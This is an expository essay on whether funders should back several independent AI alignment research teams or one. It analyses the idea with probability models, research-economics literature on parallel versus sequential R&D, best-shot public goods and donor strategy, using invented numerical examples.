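# Funding several independent AI alignment research teams rather than one

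## The argument and what it assumes

The portfolio argument in AI alignment is that the field should fund several research teams with different approaches, because each team is unlikely to succeed and one success may be enough. Alignment research is work on making AI systems, including those more capable than people, reliably act as their developers and users intend. If five teams each independently have a 10% chance of solving the problem, the chance that all five fail is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. That leaves about a 41% chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 10% if a funder supports only one team.

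The figures are invented, and the comparison makes the argument look stronger than it is, because five teams cost more than one. A fair comparison gives the single team the whole budget, and the result then depends heavily on how much five times the money would raise its 10%.

### What alignment researchers are trying to do

The best-known technique for steering what AI models do is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. This works only if people can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a strategy statement by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compares the difficulty to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice has great trouble spotting a grandmaster's.

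Anthropic has described alignment as a problem that could turn out to be anywhere from very easy to impossible. At the easy end, the techniques of 2023 are already largely sufficient. At the other end, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, and the right course is not to build one. So a funder does not know whether p, the probability that a given team produces a working solution in time, is high, low or zero.

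Part of the uncertainty arises because researchers want to make future systems safe without knowing their design, algorithms or objectives. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, called the field "inherently speculative" for this reason. Feedback is also weak. *AI risk intro 2*, an introductory article on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure will not force a solution until it is too late. It links this to the lack of consensus on how to tackle the problem, or even on which parts matter most. Anthropic is more hopeful about experiments and treats training and testing current models as the main source of ground truth, though it too expects that some problems may appear only in very advanced systems.

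Here, a team is a group that has its own leader and budget and decides for itself what to try next. It can sit inside a company, a university or a charity. An approach is a line of research with particular assumptions about future AI and a particular method. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) shows how approaches can differ. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was one of the first organisations to work on alignment, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky held that developers would have to design for safety from the ground up. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, thought that the more technical safety research people do, the later in a system's development they can incorporate the results. A team that shares Yudkowsky's view will probably work on foundations for a new kind of system, while a team that shares Steinhardt's can look for methods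 that fit the existing kind. Two teams can also share an approach, in which case both fail if its central assumption is wrong.

Success means having a working solution before developers build the systems that need it. A good paper does not count as success, nor does a method that works on today's models but fails on stronger ones.

### Where the argument comes from

The argument dates from when the field could barely fund one team. In *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Wei Dai (2012) worried about the judgement of any group trying to build "Friendly AI", then the name for an AI whose goals are good for people. Dai thought that even a group that only studied whether the project was feasible might overrate its own abilities or grow too attached to its theories to give up.

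One commenter under Dai's post responded by citing cryptographers, who choose a standard algorithm by inviting designs from dozens of teams and letting the teams attack each other's work, but doubted that a Friendly AI project would ever have the people or money for this. Another pointed to publishers who give the same text to two proofreaders. If, for example, each reader finds 20 errors and 16 of these are on both lists, the readers have caught 24 errors between them, and a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 20 / 16 = 25. This estimate holds only if the readers miss errors independently. A reply quoted a 1997 paper by Hatton on software, which reported that programmers who write the same program separately tend to make some of the same mistakes, though Hatton still judged several average versions better than one good one. These commenters mostly wanted several teams so that they could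 check each other. In the 41% example, the extra teams are instead extra attempts, and that use needs a separate defence.

MIRI planned to gather a research community and do the work itself. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, and that MIRI's mission was therefore to "just go do it". Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, said one reason was that nobody else was going to make technical progress, so it's hard to read the plan as an argument against having several teams.

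By 2017 other groups were at work, and the question had become how they should differ. Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, accepted that some of the research might prove useless. She wrote that a portfolio made it more likely that "at least some of us will be right" about the assumptions behind the work. She considered a line of research worthwhile if it helped to cover the range of reasonable assumptions about future AI, and she defended MIRI's controversial work because no other group was exploring the same combination of assumptions. She also suggested that grantmakers could filter proposals for quality and then choose among the rest by lottery.

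Her version changes the chance that at least one team succeeds. If each of the five teams relies on a different assumption, and at most one of those assumptions can be true, then at most one team can succeed. Their 10% chances therefore add up to 50%, compared with 41% for unrelated teams. If the five teams instead share one assumption that alone determines whether they succeed, the chance is 10%, the same as for one team.

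Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, asked for research agendas with "decorrelated failure modes", meaning agendas that would fail under different conditions. Kidd, who helps to run MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, also wanted more teams because the existing ones may not have time to do the work in sequence if advanced AI comes soon. In *The neglected approaches approach*, the company AE Studio adds that the dominant agendas may have settled on local maxima, where no small change would improve them even though a very different agenda would be better. It proposes taking "many shots on goal" with ideas that few people are pursuing.

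Anthropic also speaks of a "portfolio approach", but it means a range of work inside one company, chosen so that some of it is useful whether alignment turns out to be easy, hard or impossible. If one organisation can hold several approaches, the case for separate organisations needs a further reason. OpenAI gives a possible one in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which it published in February 2026 together with a grant to an outside fund. It says independent teams can test assumptions and pursue ideas that don't fit any one organisation's plans. Although OpenAI invests heavily in its own methods, it also concedes that today's dominant methods may not scale as it expects, and says that "uncorrelated work" outside the companies would then become especially important.

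Krakovna, Kidd and OpenAI only state the idea. None of them estimates any team's chance of success or offers evidence that the teams' failures would be unrelated.

### Two other claims about safety in numbers

People sometimes confuse the portfolio argument with defence in depth, which means using several protections together on one AI system, so that harm requires all of them to fail. If a developer installs five protections that each miss one dangerous action in ten, and the misses are unrelated, then one dangerous action in 100,000 gets past all five. The multiplication is the same as for the five teams, but each protection usually works, whereas the portfolio argument assumes that each team usually fails. A single team could build all five protections, and a field could fund five teams but end up with only one method, which no developer combines with any other.

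In *One or more AIs??*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky (2004) imagined a messenger with several bodily systems, who is stopped if any one of them fails on the road. A society can send two messengers, or it can merge them into one who has a spare for every system. Suppose, for illustration, that a messenger has ten systems that each fail 10% of the time. By Yudkowsky's formulas, one messenger gets through 35% of the time, and at least one of two separate messengers gets through 58% of the time. The merged messenger gets through 90% of the time, because it fails only if both copies of the same system fail. This has some bearing on research, because the portfolio argument counts only teams whose work succeeds as a whole and leaves out whatever the field could gain by combining the sound parts of different teams' work.

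Yudkowsky was replying to a proposal to build several AIs so that the others could outvote any one that had changed itself for the worse. He thought this would not help much. Several AIs that place no value on people might reach a settlement among themselves that leaves people out, so getting them to treat people well is much the same problem for a thousand AIs as for one.

The portfolio argument does not show that several companies or states should build advanced AI either. When one research team finds a method, everyone else can copy it, and the other teams' failures mainly waste time and money. A developer's failure, however, can release a dangerous system into the world. If five developers each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chances are unrelated, the same calculation as before gives a 41% chance of at least one catastrophe. There may still be good reasons to want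 several developers. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* leans against merging Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence because a single project would concentrate power, but it describes the question as very uncertain. Someone could favour ten alignment teams whether or not they accept that conclusion.

### Six premises

Getting from the example to a funding decision requires six premises. The writers above argue mainly for the third and tend to assume the second.

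1. More money for one team brings diminishing returns. If a fivefold budget raised one team's chance from 10% to 50%, splitting the money five ways would lower the odds to 41%. *There should be more AI safety orgs* defends something like this premise with an estimate of growth: a handful of existing organisations could manage a tenfold expansion in about four years, but an expansion that fast in two years probably requires new ones. The premise fails if useful research has a high price of entry, and Anthropic thinks that some of it does, because methods such as Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from written principles, only work on large models.

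2. One success is enough. Economists call a shared benefit of this kind a best-shot good, since it depends only on the most successful contributor and not on the sum of what everyone contributes. The premise would be false if a safe system needed results from several teams, or if each new kind of AI needed a new solution. Kidd gives some reason to fear the latter when he observes that new paradigms in AI considerably change the threats that researchers have to plan for.

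3. The teams do not all fail for the same reason. They needn't be fully independent, but the more their failures coincide, the less a fourth or fifth team adds. *Intellectual diversity in AI safety* warns that a field whose members share an intellectual background is more likely to make correlated mistakes, and suggests that people whose first exposure to the subject was the same scenario will go on to think along similar lines. In the extreme case the problem has no solution and every team fails together.

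4. People can recognise a success, and developers will use it. Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. A funder with five proposed solutions could then choose a false pass, a proposal that passes the available tests but does not work, and a developer could also decline a real solution because it is slow or expensive.

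5. Each team stays large enough to work. Kidd likes small organisations, on the ground that a group which outgrows its capacity to manage research loses its focus. He also thinks that people able to lead research are the scarcest resource in the field, and reports that Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, shrank partly because it could not train or hire enough research managers. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* describes the same shortage from below: the existing organisations are small and selective, and it is unclear where anyone is supposed to get good enough to join them. The premise is false if the fifth team would have money and nobody fit to run it.

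6. An extra team does no serious harm. Dai feared that some members of a team might reject its decision to give up, leave, and start building AI themselves with the dangerous knowledge that the team had developed. A more everyday worry is Kidd's remark that much of the research that people could start at once is "dual-use", meaning that it can help to make AI more capable as well as safer. If that help brings dangerous systems forward by more than the research improves the odds of controlling them, the field is better off without the extra team.

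## When dividing a budget raises the chance of success

Suppose that n teams each have the same chance p of success, and that one team's result makes no other team's success more or less likely. Each team fails with probability 1 − p, so all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each team independently has a 10% chance of success (p = 10%), the chance that at least one succeeds is 19% with two teams, 41% with five, 65% with ten and 88% with twenty. Adding more teams would keep raising this chance toward 100% if p stayed the same. But a funder with a fixed budget can only pay for more teams by making each one smaller, which will usually lower p.

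### One team or several for the same money

Let p(x) be the chance of success of a team with budget x. Chances of failure multiply, which makes different ways of dividing a budget awkward to compare, so it helps to take logarithms and define

h(x) = −ln(1 − p(x))

This measures a team's prospects on a scale where independent teams simply add up. A 10% chance corresponds to an h of 0.105 and a 50% chance to 0.693, and while the chance is small, h and p are nearly the same number. A team with budget x fails with probability exp(−h(x)), so the chance that at least one of several teams succeeds is

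1 − exp(−Σh(xᵢ))

where Σh(xᵢ) is the sum of h over all the teams. If a funder gives a whole budget B to one team, the sum is h(B). If it divides B equally among n teams, the sum is n·h(B/n). So division gives the better chance exactly when

n·h(B/n) > h(B)

The five teams with a 10% chance each have a total h of 0.527, which corresponds to a 41% chance that at least one succeeds. A single team with all five budgets would need a 41% chance of success to do as well.

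Suppose h is a straight line, h(x) = cx. Then n·h(B/n) = n·c·B/n = cB = h(B), so dividing the budget doesn't change the chance of success. With c = 0.01 per million dollars and a budget of $20 million, one team has an 18.1% chance. Twenty teams with $1 million each have about a 1% chance apiece, and the chance that at least one succeeds is also 18.1%. If c is a hundred times smaller, the chance is 0.2% either way. So the fact that each team will probably fail isn't, on its own, a reason to fund more of them.

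The condition is also stricter than "diminishing returns" may suggest. If doubling a team's budget raises its chance of success from 10% to 19%, the second half of the money adds less than the first. But two separate teams at 10% each also have a 19% chance between them, so a funder gains nothing by splitting. Some of the drop in returns is unavoidable because a chance can't go above 100%, and h corrects for this. Splitting helps only if h rises less than in proportion to the budget.

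People may associate low odds with many attempts partly because they are thinking of a problem in which the total budget isn't fixed. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, found that more approaches are worth supporting when each has a lower chance of success, but in that model each approach has a fixed price and the funder chooses how much to spend in total. Low odds are then a reason to fund more attempts, as long as each is still worth its price. The finding doesn't show how to divide a fixed budget.

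### The best size for a team

The curve for a research team probably isn't straight. A very small budget may not pay for a leader, a few researchers and the computing they need, so the first million may achieve little without a second. Once the budget is much larger, extra money mostly buys more people to pursue the same leader's ideas. *Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury, 1979) presents an economic model of firms racing to make the same invention, in which h likewise may rise faster and faster at first, but beyond some point rises more and more slowly.

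In Loury's model, h(x) is the rate at which a firm spending x makes the invention. The rate is constant over time, so the firm's chance of having the invention by time t is 1 − exp(−h(x)t). When several firms work independently, their rates add up. The h used here is Loury's rate multiplied by t, if t is the time left before developers need a solution. Doubling that time doubles every team's h but doesn't change the best way to divide the budget. A constant rate is a strong assumption, though, because it means that a team that has worked on a problem for five years without solving it is no closer to a solution than on its first day.

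The best team size follows from the condition for division. If each team gets x = B/n, the total n·h(B/n) equals B × h(x)/x. Because B is fixed, the best team size is the x that maximizes h(x)/x, the amount of h per million dollars. This size doesn't depend on B, so a funder whose budget doubles should pay for twice as many teams of the same size, provided it can find enough leaders with unrelated approaches.

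As an example, take the invented curve

h(x) = 0.2x²/(x² + 25)

with x in millions of dollars. It starts flat, steepens, and then levels off towards 0.2, so that no team, however rich, has more than about an 18% chance. Here h(x)/x is 0.2x/(x² + 25), which is highest at x = 5. With 20 million to spend, the funder has these options, among others:

| Teams | Budget of each (millions) | Chance of each | Chance that at least one succeeds |
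|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| 2 | 10 | 14.8% | 27.4% |
| 4 | 5 | 9.5% | 33.0% |
| 8 | 2.5 | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| 20 | 1 | 0.8% | 14.3% |

Splitting the budget among four teams nearly doubles the chance of success compared with funding one, but splitting it among twenty does worse than funding one because no team has enough money to get started. On this curve, a second team raises the chance of success only if the total budget is more than about 7.1 million.

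If the 0.2 in the curve becomes 0.02, every chance falls to roughly a tenth of what it was, and four teams are still best. If it becomes 2, a single team with the whole budget has an 85% chance of success, and four teams have 98%. Dividing the budget can therefore help even when one team would probably succeed. But if the 0.2 stays the same and the 25 becomes 400, a team needs 20 million instead of 5 million to get halfway to its ceiling. One team then has a 9.5% chance, and four teams together have 4.6%. If Anthropic is right that some safety research needs very large models, the curve for that research may look more like the one with 400.

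Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) argue in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* that pursuing several projects on one problem need not be wasteful. But if increasing returns to scale outweigh the benefits of diversification, they say society should pursue only one.

Splitting the budget can also help when the teams aren't equally promising. Suppose one team is on the original curve and another has an h half as large at every budget. With 10 million, the funder should give everything to the better team. With 20 million, funding only the better team gives a 17.2% chance of success, while an equal split gives 21.3%, because the second 10 million does little for a team that already has the first. A funder can sensibly back an approach it thinks is worse if the better one already has about as much money as it can use.

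In Loury's model, competing firms don't settle at the right size by themselves. Firms keep joining the race as long as they expect to profit, and if small budgets are inefficient, entry stops only when there are too many firms and each spends less than the amount at which h(x)/x is highest. Alignment teams mostly compete for grants and recognition, so the result may not carry over directly, but it is a reason for a funder not to assume that the existing teams are the right size.

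### How this differs from a financial portfolio

The word "portfolio" comes from investment, where the case for diversification is different. Suppose two shares each have an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the return varies) of 20%. If the returns are unrelated, an investor who buys half of each still expects 5%, but the standard deviation falls to about 14%. This appeals to a risk-averse investor, who would give up some expected return for a steadier one, but a risk-neutral investor, who considers only the expected return, has no reason to diversify.

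In the example with 20 million dollars, dividing the budget raises the chance of success from 17.2% to 33.0%. A solution has the same value whichever team finds it, so this almost doubles the expected value for a risk-neutral funder. The variance also rises, because failure was more predictable when the chance of success was lower. For an all-or-nothing outcome with probability P, the variance is P(1 − P), which goes from 0.14 to 0.22.

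Dasgupta and Maskin attribute the difference to the fact that often only one project in a research portfolio pays off. In their model, society benefits only from the better of two results, whichever team produced it. They describe one project whose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5, and another whose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 3 and 6. Both average 4.5. If two independent teams choose the narrow range, the better of their results averages 4.67, and if both choose the wide range, it averages 5. An investor who owned half of each project would expect 4.5 in either case and would prefer the narrow range, but society prefers the wide one because it can discard the worse result. Dasgupta and Maskin use these figures to show how a firm that takes a bigger gamble can harm its rival, but the example also explains why a funder of research may welcome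 risks that an investor would avoid.

Independent teams may duplicate each other's successes, and the duplicates are wasted if only the first success counts. Five independent teams with a 10% chance each produce half a success on average, but the chance of at least one success is only 41%. The nine-point difference comes from cases where more than one team succeeds. Dasgupta and Maskin give a repeated discovery no extra value, although they treat independent confirmation as a separate matter. If nobody can be sure that the first alignment solution works, a second team that reaches it independently may be quite valuable.

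### Who pays for a best-shot good

An alignment solution that everyone can copy is a public good, because people benefit from it whether or not they helped pay for it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished public goods by how individual efforts combine. Some depend on the sum of all efforts, as when households clean up a shared river. A weakest-link good depends on the smallest effort, just as a sea wall protects a town only as well as its lowest stretch. A best-shot good, such as a vaccine, depends on the most successful effort. If ten laboratories look for a vaccine and only one finds it, the other nine add nothing to people's protection.

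Best-shot goods invite free riding, which means leaving the effort to others and enjoying the result. If I expect my neighbour to build the one thing the whole street needs, I have little reason to build a second. In Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, theory predicts the most free riding for best-shot goods and the least for weakest-link goods, and experiments in which people moved one after another strongly confirmed this.

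Alignment teams are a milder case, because nobody knows in advance which team will succeed. If four teams together have a 33.0% chance, a fifth independent team with a 9.5% chance raises the total to 39.3%. The fifth team adds 6.4 points instead of 9.5 because its success matters only if the others fail. A donor who sees that several teams are already funded therefore has somewhat less reason to fund alignment research at all. But the same reduction applies to every independent team the donor could support, so it doesn't affect which one is best to fund.

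### Why a small donor may give everything to one team

This doesn't mean that each donor should support several teams. In *Giving your all*, Landsburg (1997) argued that people should concentrate their donations on a single cause when those donations are small relative to it. Econlib (2008) explains that unless you are both extremely wealthy and extremely generous, your gift won't turn the most important cause in the world into the second most important. The best cause for your first dollar is therefore still the best cause for your last.

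A small gift adds to h roughly the size of the gift times the slope of the curve at the team's current budget. Suppose three teams on the original curve have $5 million each and a fourth has $3 million. The slope is 0.020 per million for each of the first three and 0.026 for the fourth. A donor with $10,000 should give all of it to the fourth team, because so small a gift barely changes that team's slope. A donor with $4 million should split the money so that all four teams end up with $5.5 million. Even then, splitting raises the total chance of success only slightly, to 35.5% from the 35.1% that would result from giving everything to the fourth team.

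Landsburg also imagined a donor who has decided to give to the charity CARE before the American Cancer Society, and argued that learning that somebody else is giving to CARE too should not change the donor's mind. This is right for one other donor of ordinary means, but not when many people give. If a thousand people with $10,000 each all pick the fourth team, it ends up with $13 million and the total chance of success is 37.8%. If they instead divided their money so that each of the four teams had $7 million, the chance would be 41.1%. EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* argues that donors need to coordinate, because if everyone gives at once to the charity they think best, the group can run into diminishing returns that no single member would have caused.

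Coordination matters even more for a team that doesn't exist yet. The slope of this curve at zero is zero, so $10,000 given to a fifth team with no other money adds about one three-hundredth as much as the same gift to the team with 3 million. Small donors who compare the options one gift at a time therefore won't fund the new team. Yet with the same 10 million, the thousand donors could create a fifth team and bring all five to 5.6 million each, for a total chance of 42.7%. A pooled fund or a single large donor can pay to get the new team past the flat start of the curve, but small donors acting separately probably can't, however carefully each of them chooses.

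Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity* says that the world should try many different approaches to its problems, but that a donor should count a charity's contribution to this variety as part of its value and then give everything to the best charity. That seems right for a small donor. Its illustration is less helpful for research. It compares a lottery ticket that wins 60% of the time with one that wins 50% of the time, and concludes that all the money should go on the first. But suppose a funder can buy two tickets and needs only one win. If two 60% tickets win or lose independently, buying both gives an 84% chance of success. If they always win or lose together, the chance stays at 60%, while one ticket of each kind, drawn independently, would give 80%. Whether to fund a second research team therefore depends on whether more money for the first would buy another independent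 attempt or more of the same one.

### Whether altruists should spread their risks

Much of the argument over charitable diversification is about attitudes to risk. Reducing Suffering's *When should altruists be financially risk averse* observes that people are reasonably cautious with their own money, because meeting basic needs matters more to them than a long shot at a second mansion, and that they are usually just as cautious when they give. But a small donor's gift rarely changes how much good the next dollar can do, so this reason for caution mostly doesn't apply to small donations.

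Another possible justification for caution comes from the philosopher Lara Buchak, who has argued that a rational person may be averse to risk in the amount of good they do, not only in money. Suppose that two charities each have a 50% chance of success, independent of the other's, and that a successful one saves one life for each $1,000 it receives. A donor with $2,000 expects to save one life whether or not she splits it. Giving it all to one charity saves either two lives or none, while splitting it cuts the chance of saving nobody from 50% to 25%. Buchak's view allows the donor to prefer splitting.

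Snowden (2015), in *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences a good...*, rejects risk aversion in choices made only for the sake of others, and concludes that a donor making a one-off choice should give to a single charity. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that people may be cautious about their own prospects, but when choosing for others should maximise the expected benefit to them. Snowden accepts that more realistic situations may offer other reasons to give to several charities.

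This dispute matters less for the portfolio argument than it may seem. The two charities can save nobody, one person or two, so a cautious donor can trade a chance of the best result for protection against the worst. If one alignment solution is enough and a second adds nothing, the only possible results are success and failure, so cautious and risk-neutral funders will both choose the division most likely to succeed. Risk aversion matters again if partial results are also valuable, for example if each team's work makes AI somewhat safer even when no team solves the whole problem.

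A more practical objection to giving everything to one cause comes from Salmon's *On giving to charity*, a reply to Landsburg. Salmon said that Landsburg's argument treats a person's total giving as fixed, so that a dollar for one charity must come out of another's share, and that this described nobody he knew. Someone who gives $500 to one team because she likes its leader, and later gives $500 to another because a friend works there, might not have given the first team $1,000. The objection matters for an organisation that raises money from the public, but not for a foundation that has already set its alignment budget for the year.

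## Funding teams at the same time or one after another

A funder who wants to support five approaches can pay for them all now (parallel funding) or pay for one at a time, starting the next only if the previous one fails (sequential funding). Sequential funding is usually cheaper, because an early success makes the later attempts unnecessary, but it is slower. Economists worked out much of this trade-off in the 1950s and 1960s with weapons programmes in mind, where the buyer cared about both money and time.

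### Nelson's fighter aircraft

Richard Nelson studied the question at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he concluded that parallel projects make most sense when the Air Force wants a large technical advance, is very unsure which design is best, and can build prototypes for a small fraction of the system's total cost.

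In a 1961 paper he illustrated this with an invented fighter aircraft, an example that Scherer later reworked. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and fly. The design has a 40% chance of being good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. If the design is poor, the Air Force can still finish it, but that takes another $100 million and 50 months.

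With one prototype, the expected cost in millions is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = 90, and the expected time is 20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 58 months. With two prototypes at once, the chance that both are poor is 0.6² = 0.36, so the expected cost is 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = 88, and the expected time is 50.8 months. The second prototype costs $10 million but saves $12 million on average, because the Air Force is less likely to end up with only a poor design.

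A third prototype saves only $7.2 million, which is less than it costs, but it gets the aircraft finished another four months earlier. Nelson assumed that the Air Force would pay $1 million for each month saved, which makes three prototypes the best choice.

### Scherer's objection

Scherer pointed out that Nelson had compared only plans in which all the prototypes start together. The Air Force could instead build one, go ahead if the design is good, and otherwise drop it and build another. If it is willing to try up to three designs in this way, and finishes the third whatever the test shows, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Nelson's assumptions give these results for the main plans:

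| Plan | Expected cost ($ millions) | Expected months | Cost with delay at $1 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to two in turn | 84.0 | 62.8 | 146.8 |
| Up to three in turn | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |
| Up to four in turn | 78.2 | 67.4 | 145.6 |

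Trying up to three teams one after another saves $7.6 million compared with funding two at once, but takes about 15 months longer. It is the better plan only if each month of delay costs less than about $510,000. At Nelson's figure of $1 million a month, every parallel plan in the table beats every sequential one. Scherer was right that Nelson had left out the cheapest plans, but Nelson's advice still roughly holds for a buyer in a hurry.

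Scherer also objected to putting a fixed price on each month of delay. A successful project usually brings benefits year after year, so a buyer who finishes late loses the benefits it would have had in the meantime. The more a success is worth per year, the more it makes sense to spend on getting it sooner.

Even the poor aircraft design eventually flies, so the Air Force is choosing how much to pay for a result it is sure to get. An alignment funder, however, may pay for every team and get nothing.

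### Spreading the attempts over time

Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, considered projects that can fail outright. In the basic model, every project has the same independent chance of success, costs the same and takes one period, and the funder needs only one success. If ten projects each have a 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. If the funder runs them all at once, it pays for ten. If it runs them one at a time and stops at the first success, it pays for about 4.5 on average but may have to wait ten periods.

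A funder can also run projects in successive batches. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of success and the funder wants a 95% chance that at least one succeeds, which takes about 60 projects. Scherer calculated that the cheapest way to spread them over six periods is to run 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17. The numbers rise because the funder pays for later projects only if all the earlier ones fail, and there is only an 11% chance that it will have to pay for the last 17. On average it pays for 23 projects instead of 60. The exact pattern isn't very important, since this schedule is only 3.3% cheaper than running ten projects in every period.

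Even one pause to look at the results helps a great deal. With two periods, the cheapest plan is to run 21 projects, then 39 more if none succeeds, for an average of about 34. The first pause saves 26 projects on average, and four more pauses save only another 11. In 2011 Scherer found a similar pattern when he counted the benefits of success as well as the costs, for projects with a 1% chance of success each. Expected profit rose substantially with a second stage, but not much more with a third or fourth. In one of his cases, the best single-stage plan had 108 projects and a 66% chance of success. The best two-stage plan had up to 174 projects and an 83% chance, and the expected time rose only from 1 year to 1.42 years.

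These savings depend on success being likely, though. In Scherer's 1966 figures, running everything at once costs about 4.3 times as much as spreading the work over 25 periods when the chance of success is 99%, but only 1.4 times as much when it is 50%. If five alignment teams each had a 10% chance of success, a funder who paid for them one at a time until one succeeded would pay for 4.1 teams on average instead of five, saving less than one team's budget.

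### What favours each method

A high value of success favours parallel work in all of Scherer's models. So does a low chance of success for each project, as long as the total budget isn't fixed. Parallel work also looks better if solutions vary in quality, because the funder may get several to compare.

Learning can favour either method. If a failed project shows how to do the next one better, the funder should go more slowly, because projects that all start together can't use each other's final results. But teams working at the same time may exchange ideas or share expensive equipment. Scherer thought that lessons passed from earlier projects to later ones were probably more useful than exchanges between projects running together. He also observed that parallel projects within one organisation tend to stick to a fairly narrow approach that its leaders favour. This is a reason not to rely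 on parallel projects inside one laboratory, but it applies less to teams with separate leaders.

Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (1999) showed in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* that expensive tests favour testing one after another, and slow tests favour testing in parallel. Suppose a design problem has 15 possible solutions, each equally likely to be the only right one, and a test costs as much as a round of waiting. By their formula, the designer should test five solutions, then four, three, two and one, stopping when the right one turns up. If each test and each round costs one unit, this costs 11.7 units on average, compared with 16 for testing everything at once or one at a time.

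Loch and colleagues' batches get smaller over time, while Scherer's start small and grow. Scherer sought the cheapest way to reach a given chance of success by a fixed date and placed no value on finishing early, whereas Loch and colleagues include a cost for each round of waiting. An alignment funder that knew the deadline could leave many of its attempts for later, but without that knowledge it should start more of them early.

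The published version of *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* adds that parallel testing becomes less attractive when tests are noisy or use simulated conditions. Tests of alignment methods often use simulated conditions, because current AI models have to stand in for systems that don't exist yet. It's not clear how far the result carries over, though, because the designer in the paper's model knows that one of the solutions is right, so each failure makes the others more likely to work. An alignment team's failure may instead mean that the whole problem is harder than people thought.

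### Which approach to try first, and when to drop one

A funder who can pay for only one approach at a time has to choose an order. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, gave each option a "reservation price", the guaranteed reward that a searcher would find exactly as attractive as trying the option. The searcher should start with the option that has the highest reservation price and stop when the best result so far is higher than the reservation price of every remaining option.

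This can mean starting with the option that is worth less on its own. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop two technologies for making the same product but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal chances. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. At 10% interest per period, developing only alpha is worth 55.5 and developing only omega is worth 19.7. Yet a company that can try both does slightly better by starting with omega, for an expected value of 56.3 instead of 55.9, because it can skip alpha if omega succeeds and develop it if omega fails. An option's worst outcomes have little effect on its place in the order, since the searcher can fall back on something else.

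If every success is worth the same, the rule simplifies to starting with the option that has the best chance of success per dollar. Suppose one alignment team has a 5% chance for $2 million and another has a 10% chance for $5 million. The funder should start with the first team if there is time for both, but choose the second if there is time for only one and a solution is worth far more than either budget. Weitzman noted that a binding deadline has this kind of effect, shifting the best choice towards less risky options. He also assumed that the result of one attempt reveals nothing about the others. If it does reveal something, he thought it plausible that the searcher should start with the option whose result is most informative about the rest.

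Weitzman's model leaves out parallel work, so it doesn't help a funder who already has two teams and is deciding whether to keep both. Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1968) address this problem in *Parallel and sequential R&D strategies*, a study based on 14 projects. They describe managers who continue two or more approaches until a clear choice is possible, partly to get better information and partly as insurance in case one turns out badly. Their follow-up, *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, suggests that managers do worse when they make this decision without collecting the relevant economic data.

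As a rough example, suppose a solution is worth $100 million, the leading approach has a 60% chance of success, and a second, independent approach has a 20% chance. The second matters only if the first fails, so it is worth 0.4 × 0.2 × $100 million, or $8 million, and the manager should continue it if finishing it costs $5 million. If a test then raises the leader's chance to 90%, the second approach is worth only $2 million and the manager should drop it. In alignment, the leading team may have only a 10% chance, in which case the second team is worth nine-tenths of what it would be worth if it were the only one. The other team's lead would then not be enough reason for a funder to drop it.

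### A deadline that nobody knows

In the models so far, delay costs money or postpones the benefits. In alignment, a solution that comes too late may be useless.

Suppose again that five independent teams each have a 10% chance of finding a solution. Each team needs one period, work done in the first period is always in time, and in each later period there is a 20% chance that the deadline passes before the work is finished. The chance of success is 41% if all five teams start at once, 37% if two go first and the other three follow, and 29% if they go one at a time. The sequential plans may leave money unspent, but after the deadline it is too late to use that money to find a solution.

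Learning from early failures could make up the difference. The one-at-a-time plan would reach 41% if each of the four later teams had a chance of about 18% instead of 10%. The two-stage plan would reach it if each of the three later teams had a chance of only about 13%. A modest amount of learning is therefore enough to justify a second stage, but a long sequence is justified only if early failures teach a lot.

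The number of stages there is time for depends on which forecast is right. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus's list of questions on artificial general intelligence (AGI) showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported median dates of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. Those medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100 and use a demanding definition, under which AI has to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. None of these forecasts covers when an alignment solution becomes necessary, which could be before AI meets that definition.

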